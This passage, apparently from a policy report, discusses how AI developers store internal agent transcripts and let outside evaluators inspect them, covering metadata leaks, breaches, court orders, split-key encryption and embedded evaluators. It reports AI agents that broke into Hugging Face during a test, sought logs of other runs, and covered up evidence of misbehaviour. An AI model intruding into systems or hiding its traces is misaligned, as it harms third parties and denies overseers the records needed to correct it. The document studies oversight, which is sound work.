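Splitting the records among several stores does not clearly reduce the expected loss. Suppose a company has five stores, each with a fifth of the records and a 2 percent chance of a breach in any year. The chance that at least one store leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent, and the expected loss is 5 × 0.02 × 1/5, or 2 percent of the records. A single store with the same 2 percent chance of a breach has the same expected loss, but a breach exposes everything. This calculation values all records equally and understates the harm from a breach of the single store, because records reveal more when joined. However, a company can guard one store better than five and is less likely to forget that it exists. A company could reasonably compromise by centralising the metadata and leaving the text in separate stores, so that an inspector can find a session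 in the index and then ask for its text.

A model could also steal logs, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat observability tools, the software that records what their systems do, as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

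### What metadata gives away

Metadata can expose research without containing any text. Computing figures can give away a new training run, as Charnock and colleagues warn, and entries from a job scheduler would reveal its size too. Suppose a competitor learns that one job has occupied 12,000 chips for six weeks. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job has used

12,000 × 42 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

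The competitor can now estimate the scale of the new model, which is already above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the job then stops and the evaluation team starts sending requests to an unfamiliar model identifier, a release is probably coming soon.

During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI redacted some figures of this kind as intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues note this beside a remark that the transcripts were very long. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name for the same reason. An inspector checking a compute cap could often use monthly totals instead of the scheduler's own entries. The totals would better hide when any single job started and how large it was.

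### Leaks and court orders

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It contained over a million log entries, including chat histories, secret keys and details of internal systems. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz alerted the company. Wiz's chief technology officer thought others had probably found it before Wiz did, because it was so easy to find.

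The keys were arguably a more urgent loss than the chats, since a key may give access to other systems. A program can remove most keys from a log before storage, but an investigator may need to know which key an agent used. The company could replace each key with a label, such as "key 17", and store the list that matches labels to keys elsewhere.

The breach that affected OpenAI in November 2025 involved only metadata. An attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel, OpenAI's web analytics provider. According to OpenAI's notice to customers, the dataset included the names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of people with API accounts, which let programmers use OpenAI's models in their own software. It did not include prompts, replies, keys or API usage data. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing, because a fraudster who knows that someone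 has an account can write a more convincing email. An attacker with a similar list from an internal log would know which employees use an unreleased model, and therefore whose accounts to attack.

Courts can also order companies to keep their logs and hand them over. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. The duty to keep new logs lasted until 26 September. In November, the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

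A court can therefore override a retention period. The order concerned customers' chats, but internal transcripts could face similar demands. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transcripts of those incidents would be obvious evidence in the lawsuit.

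The safeguards in the New York Times case would work less well for research logs. Customer logs mostly contain other people's secrets, so removing names and taking a small sample protects them fairly well. Research logs contain the company's own methods, which can still be read after the names are removed. Suppose 500 of the company's sessions discuss a new way of training Heron. A random 1 percent sample would have about a 0.7 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of missing all of them, so it would almost certainly expose the method. But the same sample would probably miss a violation that occurred in only ten sessions.

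### Letting outsiders read without taking the text away

Several arrangements let an inspector check a transcript's content without getting her own copy from the company, but all of them leave someone a chance to cheat.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it hides from the outsider | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Chosen passages | Everything in those passages | The developer, by calling an embarrassment a secret |
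| Encryption with split keys | The stored archive | Nothing, once enough key-holders agree | The developer, by keeping a plain copy or leaving sessions out; key-holders who collude |
| On-site reading | The text, against bulk copying | Material outside the agreed scope | The developer, by choosing the files; the reader, by passing on what she remembers |
| Machine-written summaries | The exact wording | Whatever the model leaves out | Whoever chooses the model and its instructions |
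| Embedded evaluators | The text, which stays on company systems | Categories the company excludes | The developer, by steering the work; an evaluator who goes easy on the host |

Redaction works best when an independent reviewer sees both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic gave METR both versions of a draft sabotage risk report, and METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the unredacted version and judged the redactions on four criteria. The public then has to trust METR's opinion of the missing passages, but this is better than trusting only the company that removed them.

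Research transcripts are harder to redact than reports. In the session about Heron's data filter, the company would most like to hide the twelve lines of code that the inspector needs. If the company blacks them out, she can't tell a weakened filter from a repaired one. A published hash would let her confirm later that nobody had changed the hidden lines, but she still wouldn't know what the code did.

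Encryption with split keys prevents any one person from opening the archive. Adi Shamir described a simple method in 1979. To let any two of three people recover a secret number s, the company picks a random number a and gives each person one value of

f(x) = s + ax

If s is 7 and a is 4, the values for x = 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19. The holders of 11 and 15 can see that the values rise by 4 each step, so f(0) must be 7. Someone who holds only 11 can't work this out, because 11 also fits s = 5 with a = 6, and many other pairs. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so that a single share gives no information about the secret.

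The developer, an outside evaluator and a neutral custodian could each hold a share of the key, with any two shares enough to open a session. If the developer refused, the evaluator and the custodian could open it together. Each session should have its own key, so that opening the session about the filter does not expose the rest of the archive. A thief who copied the stored files could not read them without two shares. But the text is readable before it is encrypted, and the developer's own monitor has to read it then. Split keys therefore protect the archive from thieves much better than they protect an evaluator from a dishonest developer. They also add a risk, since the text is lost for good if two of the three parties lose their shares.

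With machine-written summaries, the inspector writes questions and a model inside the company answers them from the transcripts. She might ask whether and when any session in June changed the data filter. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that the answers would need checking. One of the agents that Wijk and colleagues used for analysis overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. Even if the model passes a test with planted violations, it is safer to use its summaries to choose which transcripts to read than to rely on the summaries alone.

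### METR's six days at OpenAI

The same investigation is the best-documented example of on-site reading. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and spent six days on its premises over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask its staff for data. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misconduct. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned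 repairs were also out of scope.

The investigators received better data with each request. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss misconduct that nobody thought to look for. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for the message board's address. They never got to question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

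METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free computing credits and used about $400,000 worth, mostly to have a model read the transcripts. That is roughly $300 per transcript. An outside investigator with a small budget could not have done the same work unless OpenAI or someone else had covered the cost.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, so the public version paraphrases some of the others. The investigators could signal important redactions through a statement on the first page, which says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They would have had to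 change that statement if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important and the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe the gap. Readers would then have known that something was missing, but not what it was.

The statement depends on METR's judgement of what is important. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four companies' internal agents. It acknowledges there that companies removed some interesting supporting details, but it did not qualify the statement as a result. The companies could not veto that report, but each could leave the project silently before approving the release of its information. These terms were still better than in October 2025, when METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish a review of the company's fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

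Critics object that OpenAI set the terms of its own investigation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say that as far as they know, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. The agreed dates excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

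They reply that they stand by their conclusions despite these pressures, and that OpenAI answered questions openly and supplied more data on request. OpenAI brought them in before its own investigation had finished, so it could not know everything they would find. Their report also made public evidence that was missing from OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company's 37-page account included a hypothetical message between agents but none of the real examples that its staff had presented at a conference.

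The reply is fairly convincing about the questions the investigators answered, but it does not help with those they were not allowed to ask. A regulator cannot learn from their report, however honest, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, so she can follow up on a suspicious transcript without negotiating another visit. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this.

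Anthropic has started to carry out its pledge. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began to receive this access in October and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, but not to user data, legal material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. This is a clear improvement on the August terms at OpenAI, because a company that must define what is confidential in advance will find it harder to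 use confidentiality as a pretext for removing unwelcome findings.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Some of the details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Host | Arrangement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
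| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; its monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff |

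Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The terms for Apollo support his argument. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold material that is technically difficult to provide, risky for security or protected as intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

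Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency", and they serve much the same purpose as METR's statement on redactions. Unlike a statement on redactions, they also cover evidence that an evaluator never received.

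Conversations with staff can lead an evaluator to transcripts she wouldn't have known to request, but only if employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

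The evaluators' own independence is also in question. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such significant business ties. METR avoids that conflict, but it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff. It also discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies.

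SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites these ties and argues that METR also lacks the staff and authority to be a real check. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but METR lacks their authority because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR is therefore a poor substitute for a regulator, but its staff can read transcripts that no regulator currently sees.

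Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, a target that was still open in late November. Anthropic says the proposal will cover how to fund evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Those protections will do little unless the proposal also specifies who can end an evaluator's access, and whether a company can do so after a finding it dislikes.
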